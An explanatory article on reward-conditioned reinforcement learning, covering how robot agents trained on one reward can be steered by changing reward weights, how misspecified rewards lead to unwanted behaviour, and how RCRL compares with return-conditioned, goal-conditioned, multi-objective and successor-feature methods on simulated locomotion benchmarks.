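# Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning: Steerable Agents and Misspecified Rewards

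## Rewards, stored experience and the problem of a wrong reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. A designer writes the rule that turns events into that number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Usually the agent is trained on a single fixed rule. In reward-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the reward as well as its observations, and learns to act differently under different descriptions. If training succeeds, someone can later change the agent's behaviour by changing the description.

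*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) proposed RCRL, in which an agent gathers experience under a single reward and learns from it about many rewards. The paper's March 2026 version presented RCRL partly as an answer to the old problem that the reward a designer writes down may not be the one the designer meant. It described an agent with one fixed reward as "brittle to reward misspecification".

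### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The agent observes a state, which is its situation as described by its inputs. For a walking robot, these inputs might be joint angles and velocities. The agent then takes an action, such as applying a set of torques at the joints. It receives a reward and observes a new state, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

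An action that pays now may cost a great deal later, so the agent's target is the sum of rewards over time, which the field calls the return. Most algorithms discount it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward counts for about 37 per cent as much if it arrives a hundred steps later. If a task has a definite end, its rewards can also be added up without a discount. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for whole car journeys in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, on the view that discounting helps deep learning algorithms solve such a task but is not part of the task itself.

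The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It obeys a bookkeeping rule. On average, the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the position it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. A learning algorithm starts with poor estimates of Q and moves the left side of the equation towards the right side, one recorded step at a time. Many algorithms use two neural networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates their long-run value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the actor uses the critic's prediction errors to improve.

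On-policy algorithms learn only from steps the current policy has just taken. Off-policy algorithms can learn about one policy from steps taken by another. They keep past steps in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. Once the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that on-policy training tends to be more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of the same data.

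A stored step usually consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The states and the action record what physically happened, and only the reward depends on the designer's rule. So if the buffer also holds the measurements the rule used to compute the reward, one can later calculate the step's reward under a different rule and use it in the equation for Q instead. This works only for steps the robot actually took.

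### Rewards made of several parts

Few rewards for robots rest on a single measurement. A designer picks several, the reward components, such as forward speed, upright posture or energy use, and combines them. Nauman and colleagues write the result as

r_ψ(s, a) = f(ψ, c₁(s, a), …, c_k(s, a))

where c₁ to c_k are the components, f is the formula that combines them, and ψ is the reward specification: the weights, exponents or choice of formula that turn the components into one number.

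The commonest formula is linear, a weighted sum:

r_ψ = ψ₁c₁ + ψ₂c₂ + … + ψ_kc_k

A positive weight rewards a component and a negative weight penalizes it. The ratio of two weights sets the trade-off between their components, such as how much extra effort a little extra speed is worth. For the simulated humanoid in OpenAI Gym, one of the test suites that Nauman and colleagues used, the components are a reward for staying upright, a reward for moving forward and a penalty on the control signals.

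The multiplicative formula raises each component to an exponent and multiplies:

r_ψ = c₁^ψ₁ × c₂^ψ₂ × … × c_k^ψ_k

Suppose posture and speed each score between 0 and 1. With both exponents at 1, a step with posture 0.9 and speed 0.4 earns 0.36, and so does a step that scores 0.6 on both. If the exponent on speed is raised to 2, the first step earns 0.144 and the second 0.216. Exponents therefore do roughly the same job as weights in a sum, except that a component at zero makes the whole reward zero. Designers use products when they want the agent to do well on every component at once. The simulated dogs of the DeepMind Control Suite, another of the RCRL test suites, earn a standing score multiplied by a moving score, so a dog that slides along on its side at the right speed earns very little.

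The two formulas also require different stored data. Under a weighted sum, the return of a whole route is the weights applied to the component totals, so the totals are enough to rescore it. Under a product, routes with the same totals can have different returns. For example, two steps with components (1, 0) and (0, 1) earn nothing, while two steps of (0.5, 0.5) earn 0.5 between them. Rescoring experience under both kinds of formula therefore requires keeping the components of every step.

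Most rewards used in practice are weighted sums, and people set the weights largely by trial and error. Knox and colleagues wrote to research groups that had trained self-driving cars with reinforcement learning. All eight groups that described their process had started with a linear reward and then changed the weights or components by hand until the car drove acceptably. Language models that write rewards do something similar. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a model writes reward code and revises it after seeing the results, and found diminishing returns from further revision. Its likely explanation is that most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

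Choosing reward weights is hard even for specialists. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, were told which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and could revise their weights as often as they liked. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and measured how often the craft landed on the pad. Five participants had seen only the returns that their weights gave to each clip. Their rewards produced an average success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which probably means that one person's reward worked and the other four failed. The other six had also seen a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences,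 and their rewards averaged 0.63. Both groups changed their weights more than 40 times on average.

These groups are tiny. Still, the participants had an easier job than most designers, because they only had to choose the weights. The study assumes that the eight components are enough to express the goal.

### The reward written down and the reward meant

The nominal reward, ψ*, is the specification under which the agent acts and gathers experience during training. The intended reward is the specification that would express what the people responsible want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction, calling the two the "proxy" and "true" rewards, but it uses the star for the true reward, whereas RCRL uses it for the nominal one. In its example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. She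 has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so her reward has no penalty for lava, and the robot drives straight through lava when it later encounters some.

Reward misspecification means a difference between the nominal and the intended reward that changes which behaviour is best. The difference may be a missing component, as with the lava, or only a different weight. Doubling every weight in a linear reward is not misspecification, because every route then scores twice as much and the best route is still the best.

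A small example with a wrong weight shows how the damage arises. A delivery robot carries parcels through a building. Its reward has two components, progress and disturbance to the people there, and a weight λ on the second:

reward = progress − λ × disturbance

The robot can take one of two routes. Fast cuts through the busy part of the building and totals 10 for progress and 6 for disturbance. Slow goes round the back and totals 6 for progress and 1 for disturbance. Fast scores 10 − 6λ and Slow scores 6 − λ, so the two are equal when 4 = 5λ, or λ = 0.8. Fast is better below that value and Slow is better above it.

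| λ | Fast | Slow | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (nominal) | 7 | 5.5 | Fast |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | tie |
| 1.5 (intended) | 1 | 4.5 | Slow |

The designer set λ = 0.5, so the robot learns to take Fast. The people in the building mind disturbance three times as much as the designer assumed, so a reward that matched their preferences would have λ = 1.5. Under that reward, Fast is worth 1 and the route the robot rejected is worth 4.5, so the robot loses 3.5 because of the wrong weight.

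The loss depends on whether the written and intended values of λ fall on opposite sides of the tie at 0.8 and, if they do, on how far the intended value is from the tie. The size of the error in λ is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss. If the designer had written 0.9 instead of the intended 1.5, the weight would still have been far off, but the robot would have taken Slow and there would have been no loss. If the designer writes 0.75 and the intended value is 0.85, an error of 0.1 is enough to make the robot take the wrong route, but the loss is only 0.25.

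The mistake doesn't show up in the training record either. The robot found the best route under the reward it had, and its return of 7 is correct. To find the mistake, someone has to take two routes that people can rank with confidence and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Knox and colleagues did this with published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway through the trip. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher total.

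They also computed the crash rate at which each reward gives driving and staying parked the same score, as in the tie at λ = 0.8. For all nine rewards, this rate was at least as high as their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One reward came from a racing game, where crashing is part of the fun, but that doesn't justify the high rates for the other eight.

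Standard benchmarks have the problem too, including HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks on which Nauman and colleagues tested RCRL. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the rewards for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and two raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers earned comparable scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The raters were two of the paper's authors, and an unnatural gait can still be acceptable. But a robot that rocks in place is not walking, so a high score on such a task doesn't show that the agent does what its designers intended.

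### What a changeable reward might offer

Suppose the delivery robot had learned both routes and took λ as an input. The simplest hope is that people could then steer it without further training. If they raised λ from 0.5 to 1.5, the robot would go round the back from the next delivery on.

A second hope is that the robot can adapt when preferences change. The building may become a hospital, or the night staff may want quiet where the day staff wanted speed. The robot should follow the new preference at once, or after much less practice than a new robot would need. Knox and colleagues saw a use for this in driving, where the proper weight on each group's interests varies with the region and the local driving culture. A designer could write a separate reward for each setting or, as they suggested, include the setting in what the car observes so that one policy could serve them all.

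The most ambitious hope is that such an agent will still perform well when its reward is wrong. Nauman and colleagues write that training on many reward specifications "encourages robustness to reward misspecification". For the delivery robot, that would have to mean recovering some of the 3.5 even though the person who typed 0.5 thought it was the right number.

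## How conditioning on a reward differs from conditioning on a return, a goal or a task

Like RCRL, several older methods train one agent whose behaviour depends on an extra input. In RCRL that input is the reward specification ψ. In the older methods it is an amount of reward, a place to reach or a set of weights, depending on the method. All these methods have similar names and share some techniques, but they differ in what a user can correct once the reward turns out to be wrong.

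### The older meaning of the name

Before 2026, "reward-conditioned" usually described a policy that takes an amount of reward as an input. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, trained policies of the form π(a | s, Z). In the simpler version, Z is the return from the current step to the end of the run. In the other, Z is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. "Return-conditioned" is a clearer name for a policy that receives a target return under one fixed reward function.

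The method treats a mediocre run as an optimal example of how to get a mediocre return. The agent draws a target return and acts with that target as an input. The algorithm then relabels every step with the return the run actually earned, and trains a network by ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state and that return. Later targets move towards the highest returns so far. The simpler version needs no critic and no equation for Q, which was much of its appeal, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledged a significant gap between their results and those of the best reinforcement-learning algorithms.

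Schmidhuber published a closely related method, upside-down reinforcement learning, in the same year. Nauman and colleagues describe its policy as receiving a command that combines a desired return with a time horizon. Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the model reads a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions and produces the next action. The return-to-go is the part of the requested return still to be earned, so it falls as rewards come in.

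In the older usage, *RvS* (2021) applied "reward-conditioned" to policies whose input is the average reward per step over the rest of a run. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, still use "reward conditioning" for a method that updates a policy by conditioning its actions on a reward threshold. Neither usage involves changing the reward function.

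### Asking for more of the wrong reward

Suppose the delivery robot's log holds four kinds of run: the two routes from before and two variants of Fast. On a Rush run, the robot speeds through the busy corridors and fits in extra deliveries. On a Delayed run, it takes the Fast route but loses time waiting for a lift.

| Run | Progress | Disturbance | Return at λ = 0.5 (nominal) | Return at λ = 1.5 (intended) |
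|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 14 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Slow | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Delayed | 8.5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

A return-conditioned policy learns from the returns in the nominal column, so an operator who wants the best service will ask for a return of 8 and get Rush, the worst of the four for the people in the building. When the reward is wrong, asking for a higher return produces more of whatever the reward wrongly favours.

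The operator could request a lower return. A request for 5.5 sometimes produces Slow, but Delayed runs also earned 5.5, so the target return can't distinguish a quiet delivery from a botched one. If the log holds equal numbers of Slow and Delayed runs, the policy chooses each half the time and averages 2 under the intended reward. With a reward-conditioned agent, the operator would instead set λ to 1.5, and a well-trained agent would take Slow. Both approaches require someone to notice that the robot is too disruptive, but changing λ corrects the quantity that was wrong.

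*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a halfway case, in which a policy is conditioned on a vector of returns, one for each objective. An operator could then ask for 6 units of progress and 1 of disturbance without setting λ, but would have to name a combination that the robot can achieve. No run in the log has 10 units of progress and 1 of disturbance, so the policy has no example of that pair to learn from.

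### Luck and missing combinations

Even under a correct reward, return-conditioned policies have trouble with chance. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived what such a policy learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the policy that gathered the data and g is the requested return. The new policy starts from β and shifts towards actions that made a return of exactly g more likely, which may not be the actions with the highest average return.

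In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. When asked for 1, the policy always gambles, because only the gamble has ever given 1, and its average reward is 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would make it choose the safe action. In another of their examples, no request makes the policy always choose the better action. A good action succeeds nine times in ten but makes up only a tenth of the log, while a bad action succeeds one time in ten and makes up the rest. Each action therefore accounts for half the successes in the log, and a policy that imitates those successes picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts, where the good action alone would succeed in 90 per cent.

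Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. In the second example, it raises the rate from 18 to 50 per cent, a large gain. If the agent gathers fresh data with the new policy and repeats the step, the rate rises to 82 per cent and then to 89. Brun and Sun proved that such repetition converges on the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example of two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one step closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy. By Brun and Sun's formula, the agent would need about 150 exact steps to choose the better action 95 per cent of the time.

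Those guarantees depend on a definition of success that matches the real objective, and a high return threshold may not match it. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions, one of which reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 and often gave rewards near 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold singled out the reliable action, but an extreme one favoured the volatile actions because they occasionally gave higher rewards. A target return can thus add a second misspecification to any already in the reward.

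For near-optimal results, Brandfonbrener and colleagues need an almost deterministic environment, a requested return that occurs often enough in the data, and a request that falls by each reward as it arrives. Under those conditions, the policy misses the requested return by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the chance at each step that something other than the usual outcome occurs, α is the probability of the requested return in the data, and H is the number of steps. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) adds that the policies and values these methods learn change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random. A corridor full of people is a good deal more than slightly random.

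Return conditioning also struggles with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different runs. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three recorded runs, with returns of 80, 81 and 75. Plain return conditioning can at best reproduce the 81, although the first action of that run followed by different later actions would earn more. The equation for Q needs no extra mechanism to stitch, because it values each step by the best continuation from the next state, whichever run that came from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic task of H steps in which return conditioning needs on the order of 10^(H/2) runs to learn the right first action, or about ten billion runs when H is 20.

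To fix this, Liu and colleagues proposed conditioning the policy at every step on the highest return that the data support from the current state, instead of on what remains of the return originally requested. They proved that this does at least as well as the ordinary procedure, and that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. Their result narrows the gap with Q-based methods. The reward function stays fixed, however, so the delivery robot would still rush, and would do so more efficiently.

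### Goals in place of rewards

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a goal state g as an input and usually earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the policy rarely reaches the goal, so most runs earn no reward. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by relabelling a failed run as if its final state had been the goal. If a robot sets out for the third floor and gets stuck on the second, the method relabels the run as a successful one to the second floor. The method can use almost any experience, provided that a program can check whether a state meets a goal.

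Hindsight replay takes the new goal from the run itself, which guarantees that the run succeeds at it. RCRL also relabels, by recalculating the reward of a stored step under an alternative specification ψ. But it draws ψ without regard to what happened in the run, so a step may earn very little under its new specification, and the critic learns from such steps too. A goal also specifies only a destination, so it can't distinguish Fast from Slow, which end at the same door. For the robot to prefer one of them, it needs a reward for what happens on the way.

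Some methods skip the critic and imitate the relabelled runs. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analysed this family, which covers goals, returns and sets of reward functions. They treated training as two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour under all its instructions, so a robot that turned left on day shifts and right on night shifts becomes one that turns each way half the time. The second shifts that average towards actions that lead to the requested outcome. The second step improves the behaviour, but the first can worsen it by more.

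In their example with two tasks and a single decision, the resulting policies earned about 13 per cent less than the policies that gathered the data. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, and in some problems repeating the process makes the policy worse each time. The averaging disappears if the agent gathers data for only one outcome, but then the guarantee covers only that outcome. For several outcomes, Eysenbach and colleagues divide out the average policy. RCRL avoids this fault differently. Its critic estimates the long-run value of an action under each ψ, so the actor doesn't have to copy the logged actions.

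### Weights over several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the closest to RCRL. In the preference-conditioned form, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan developed in 2019, the policy π(a | s, w) receives a vector of weights w, and the reward is the weighted sum of the components. For a linear reward, w and ψ are the same. A user can ask for any trade-off between the listed components but cannot ask for an unmeasured component.

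The methods differ in how they gather experience. A multi-objective agent acts under many weightings during training, so the delivery robot would make some of its trips at λ = 1.5 and learn the back route by using it. An RCRL agent always acts under the nominal λ = 0.5, so it has to learn about the back route from whatever trips it happened to make there. The advantage is that it does all its practice on the task its designers chose.

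### Predicting the components

Successor features separate what a policy will bring about from how much anyone values it. For each component cᵢ, the agent learns the expected discounted total that follows an action:

Cᵢ(s, a) = E[cᵢ,₁ + γcᵢ,₂ + γ²cᵢ,₃ + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum, the weights come out of the expectation, and the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = w₁C₁(s, a) + w₂C₂(s, a) + … + w_kC_k(s, a)

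For the delivery robot, Fast has the vector (10, 6) and Slow has (6, 1), so the agent can calculate their values under any λ with one line of arithmetic, without training on the new weights.

However, evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one. Each vector describes a particular policy. An agent that has learned vectors only for Rush and Fast will correctly score them at −4 and 1 when λ rises to 1.5, but it will pick Fast because it has no vector for Slow. Universal successor feature approximators, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, give the agent more policies to choose from by making the vectors depend on a task description. The agent then compares the predictions for several policies and takes the action with the highest value under the new weights.

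RCRL instead learns a single number, Q(s, a, ψ), for each specification. It can't calculate the value for a new weighting exactly, so it relies on the network to generalize from the weightings it trained on. But it doesn't need a linear reward, whereas the vector of totals doesn't contain enough information to rescore a product of components. One could add the product as another component, but every new pair of exponents would need its own component.

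Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, go further and predict the states themselves. If M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′, then for a reward that depends on the state,

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all s′

Two networks, one forward and one backward, approximate these visits for a whole family of policies. After training, a user can supply almost any reward function over states, including products and quantities that nobody listed beforehand. Predicting visits to every relevant state requires broad experience, and Nauman and colleagues note that these methods usually learn from large data sets gathered without a reward.

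### A comparison on ten tasks

Nauman and colleagues compared these approaches on all ten walker, dog and humanoid tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. They built all the methods on the same existing learning algorithm, or backbone, with a budget of 500,000 environment interactions and five repetitions with different random seeds. The scores are areas under the learning curve (AUC), so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. Each cell gives the score on the nominal reward, followed by the score on the alternatives.

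| Method | Walker | Dog | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task training | 790 / 240 | 420 / 162 | 99 / 48 |
| RCRL | 828 / 633 | 441 / 324 | 154 / 130 |
| Preference-conditioned multi-objective | 807 / 797 | 238 / 230 | 138 / 136 |
| Universal successor features | 635 / 588 | 48 / 49 | 3 / 4 |
| Forward-backward, online | 81 / 84 | 18 / 18 | 2 / 2 |
| Forward-backward, starting from RCRL's data | 642 / 392 | 95 / 80 | 6 / 5 |

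The multi-objective method is a version of Yang and colleagues' algorithm with relabelling, so comparing it with RCRL is a close test of whether the agent should also act under the alternative rewards. On Walker, doing so raises the score on the alternatives from 633 to 797 and lowers the nominal score only from 828 to 807, so it is worthwhile if the alternatives matter. On Humanoid, the two methods score about the same on the alternatives. On Dog, RCRL scores much higher on both the nominal reward and the alternatives. A simulated dog is hard to control, and 500,000 steps divided among many objectives may have been too few to learn any of them well. A longer run could change that result.

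The budget puts forward-backward methods at an even greater disadvantage. To account for this, Nauman and colleagues gave one version the experience from an RCRL run, which raised its nominal Walker score from 81 to 642. This is strong evidence that the online version lacked useful data. But the RCRL data was also a poor match, because it came from an agent pursuing the nominal reward. Forward-backward methods are meant to learn from broad exploration, and they can learn little about other gaits from data dominated by one.

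For an engineer who knows the family of rewards in advance and can run 500,000 steps, the comparison is fair, and RCRL or the multi-objective method is the better choice. It is much weaker evidence about forward-backward methods in their usual setting, because the alternative rewards in the test came from the kind of family that RCRL trains on, and the main reason to learn a forward-backward representation is to handle rewards that nobody specified beforehand. A fairer test of that ability would train both methods on the same large, varied data set and score them on rewards kept out of RCRL's training.

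## Whether training on other rewards improves the original task

RCRL might still help a designer who has the right reward and never plans to change it, because an agent that also learns what its steps would have earned under other rewards may learn the original task faster. In the later version of their paper, Nauman and colleagues lead with this claim and describe steering as "a secondary capability".

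Faster learning is separate from tolerance of a wrong reward. Tests of learning speed score the agent only on ψ*, on the assumption that ψ* is correct. If the delivery robot settles on the Fast route after half as many trips, that is an improvement when λ = 0.5 is the right weight. But when the people in the building want λ = 1.5, it means the robot starts disturbing them sooner.

### Results with three backbones

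Nauman and colleagues added reward conditioning to three existing algorithms and compared each with its original form on the nominal reward.

| Backbone | Tasks | Seeds | Gain from RCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 23, each learned by its own agent | 10 | about 10% better performance |
| BRC | 33, in three groups, one agent per group | 5 | 2.3 times the sample efficiency on the dog tasks |
| DrQv2 | 9, learned from images | 5 | 10% higher final score, 17% higher AUC |

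*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm that holds the size of its network weights constant so that training stays stable as the network grows. SimbaV2 reached an average normalized score of 0.848 on the paper's 57 benchmark tasks, compared with 0.818 for the most computationally intensive version of its predecessor. That improvement was less than 4 per cent, so a further 10 per cent is a large gain, although the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

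Because their computing budget was limited, Nauman and colleagues used 23 of the 57 tasks: 14 from HumanoidBench, five from OpenAI Gym and the four dog tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. For each task, they made the alternative rewards by randomly rescaling the nominal weights or exponents. Every task counts equally in the average, so HumanoidBench makes up about 60 per cent of it. As the hopping and rocking controllers showed, a higher score on HumanoidBench doesn't necessarily mean better walking.

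The gain also varies between robots. In the ten-task comparison with the multi-objective and successor-feature methods, RCRL raised the nominal score by about 5 per cent on the walker and dog tasks and by 56 per cent on the humanoid tasks. The single-task agent had learned very little on the humanoid tasks in its 500,000 steps.

BRC is a backbone for training one agent on many tasks at once. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, combining a very large critic with a learned code that identifies the current task to the network. All three RCRL authors worked on BRC. The RCRL tests used groups of 4, 9 and 20 tasks, and the alternative rewards for each task came from other tasks with the same robot body. A sample efficiency of 2.3 on the dog tasks means the agent needed about 43 per cent as many steps to reach the same score.

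The dog tasks are unusually well suited to training on other rewards because their rewards differ only in the target speed, which is 0, 1, 4 or 9 metres per second. The moving score is full at any speed between the target and twice the target, so a dog that tries to run but manages only 1.5 metres per second would still earn the full moving score for walking. Plain BRC would use that step only to learn about running, while RCRL also uses it to learn about walking. Each of the four tasks can learn from the other three tasks' data, which adds twelve combinations of reward and data.

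HumanoidBench offers fewer alternative rewards. Its stair and slide tasks have identical rewards and differ only in the surroundings, which the robot's inputs don't describe, so relabelling between them would add nothing. Nauman and colleagues therefore kept only rewards that gave different values on the recorded steps.

The image-based tests used DrQv2 (Yarats et al., 2021). SimbaV2 and BRC both rescale rewards to a standard range and train the critic to predict a distribution over possible returns, which keeps a reward with large numbers from dominating the others. DrQv2 does neither, and RCRL still improved it, so the gain doesn't depend on these measures, at least when the alternatives stay close to the nominal reward. AUC rose by 17 per cent and final score by 10 per cent, which suggests that the conditioned agent was further ahead earlier in training. The tests left out two tasks from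 the usual set because their rewards consist of a single number, which leaves nothing to reweight.

Nauman and colleagues computed 95 per cent confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the recorded runs many times to see how much the average varies. These intervals mainly reflect variation between random seeds, so they can't show whether the gain would carry over to tasks outside these benchmarks, nearly all of which involve simulated bodies learning to move or balance.

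### Extra supervision or something else

One way that learning about other rewards may help with the nominal one is by teaching the critic differences that the nominal reward can hide. In the delivery robot example, a Fast run with 10 units of progress and 6 of disturbance returns 7 at the nominal λ = 0.5, and so does a run with 7 units of progress and no disturbance. A critic that learns only from the nominal reward can treat the two runs as the same. At λ = 1.5 they return 1 and 7, so a critic that also learns from this reward has to separate progress from disturbance. If it can do so, its estimates at λ = 0.5 may also improve, for example in a corridor where the crowd has thinned out.

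On this account, the agent improves because it gets more information from each step it has taken. A different explanation would be extra coverage, where the agent improves because it has visited more states. In the single-task tests, RCRL always acts under the nominal reward and takes no additional steps, so it doesn't get coverage by practising other objectives. It may get some indirectly, because an agent that learns faster reaches new states sooner.

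The two explanations are harder to separate in the multi-task tests. The dog's running attempts give the walking task data it would otherwise never have used, including movements that a walking agent might not try. The figure of 2.3 therefore reflects both shared coverage and extra supervision.

The ten-task comparison suggests that coverage is not the main cause. If it were, an agent that deliberately explored under many rewards should do better than RCRL. The multi-objective agent explored this way, but it scored below RCRL on the nominal reward for all three bodies, and below the single-task agent on Dog.

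Another possibility is that the varied rewards act as noise. Engineers often alter training data at random, for example by shifting an image a few pixels, to stop a network from fitting accidental details. Nauman and colleagues compare their method to this kind of data augmentation. To test whether variation alone was enough, they kept the relabelled rewards but stopped giving ψ to the actor and critic. Performance on the 14 HumanoidBench tasks dropped by up to 40 per cent.

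Suppose half of the delivery robot's training uses λ = 0.5 and half uses λ = 1.5, but λ is not an input to the network. The network learns each route's average reward, which is 4 for Fast and 5 for Slow. The robot therefore takes Slow and earns 5.5 under the nominal reward instead of 7. It has learned the best route for λ = 1, a value that was never used in training.

The drop was larger when the alternatives came from other tasks than when they were rescaled versions of the nominal reward, as one would expect from averaging the rewards. Random rescaling multiplies each weight by a random factor, and these factors all have the same average, so for a weighted sum, the average of the rescaled rewards is a multiple of the nominal reward and the best behaviour stays the same. An average of rewards for crawling, standing and running doesn't correspond to any of these tasks. With ψ as an input,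 the two kinds of alternative brought similar gains.

Nauman and colleagues also varied α, which sets how training is divided between the nominal reward and the alternatives. They tried five values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the same 14 tasks, with eight seeds each. RCRL performed well at every value and best when alternative rewards made up 30 to 50 per cent of the updates. At one extreme of α, nine-tenths of the updates used alternative rewards, which don't count towards the score. Since the agents still did well, they must have carried over much of what they learned from those rewards to the original task.

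More computation is a serious alternative explanation for the gain. At each update, RCRL with SimbaV2 draws 512 stored steps, 256 with the nominal reward and 256 with another one. A plain agent with a batch of 256 trains on the same number of nominal examples but half as many examples in total. A fair comparison has to give the plain agent a batch of 512 as well.

Network size may also matter, because a small network may not have room for the values of many rewards. In the BRC paper, Nauman and colleagues found that a larger critic accounted for about 60 per cent of their method's improvement, more than any other change. When they gave each task its own output layer, multi-task training beat single-task training only above a certain network size.

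Nauman and colleagues compared RCRL with batch sizes of 256 and 512 and network widths of 128 and 512, and they still attribute the gain to the variety of rewards. Those batch sizes match the single-task tests, but RCRL with BRC used 2,048 examples per update, half of them relabelled, so the multi-task result needs a separate control.

### Which rewards help

Some alternatives help more than others, and a few do harm. To measure this, Nauman and colleagues took eight HumanoidBench tasks. Two of them share a reward, so each task has six distinct alternatives, which makes 48 pairs of a nominal task and an alternative reward. They trained an agent on each task with all six alternatives and then again with one left out, for a million steps and with ten seeds per variant. The contribution of reward j to task i is the difference:

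C(i, j) = AUC on task i with all six alternatives − AUC on task i without reward j

The contributions ranged from −5 to 10 per cent. A negative value means that the agent learned the nominal task better without that reward.

This measure can understate the value of rewards that overlap. If the critic learns much the same thing from the walking and running rewards, the agent can lose either without much harm, and both contributions will be close to zero, even though losing both might hurt performance a lot. The method also takes too much compute for choosing rewards in practice, since rating six alternatives for a single task requires 70 full training runs.

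Choosing alternative rewards would take less compute if a designer could rely on a property measured during one run. Nauman and colleagues examined two such properties. The first was similarity, measured as the correlation between the nominal and the alternative reward. Its correlation with the contributions was −0.41, so less similar rewards tended to help more. This makes sense if a near-copy of the nominal reward adds little to what the critic learns from the nominal reward itself.

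The second was gradient conflict. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of examples would move the network's weights. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, or

g_nominal · g_alternative < 0

When the gradients of two rewards conflict, a small step that reduces the error on one reward increases it on the other. Researchers in multi-task learning usually treat this conflict as a problem, and some have built algorithms to remove it. In the RCRL study, however, rewards whose gradients conflicted more often with the nominal one tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.51 between the frequency of conflict and a reward's contribution.

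Under RCRL, the frequency of conflict between the gradients of the nominal and the alternative rewards fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Two unrelated directions would conflict about half the time, so 0.51 is close to chance. At 0.07, an update that helps with one reward nearly always helps with the other. This could explain the gain. Training on conflicting rewards may lead the agent to find internal features that are useful for all of them, and so to learn the nominal task better.

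Nauman and colleagues caution that their results don't establish such a cause, and there are several reasons to agree. A reward that differs from the nominal one carries new information and probably tends to produce conflicting gradients, so the new information alone could explain the result. Causation could also run the other way, with conflict falling because the agent has learned well. And conflict depends on things other than the rewards. In the BRC paper, Nauman and colleagues found that it became less frequent as the network grew, with the tasks unchanged.

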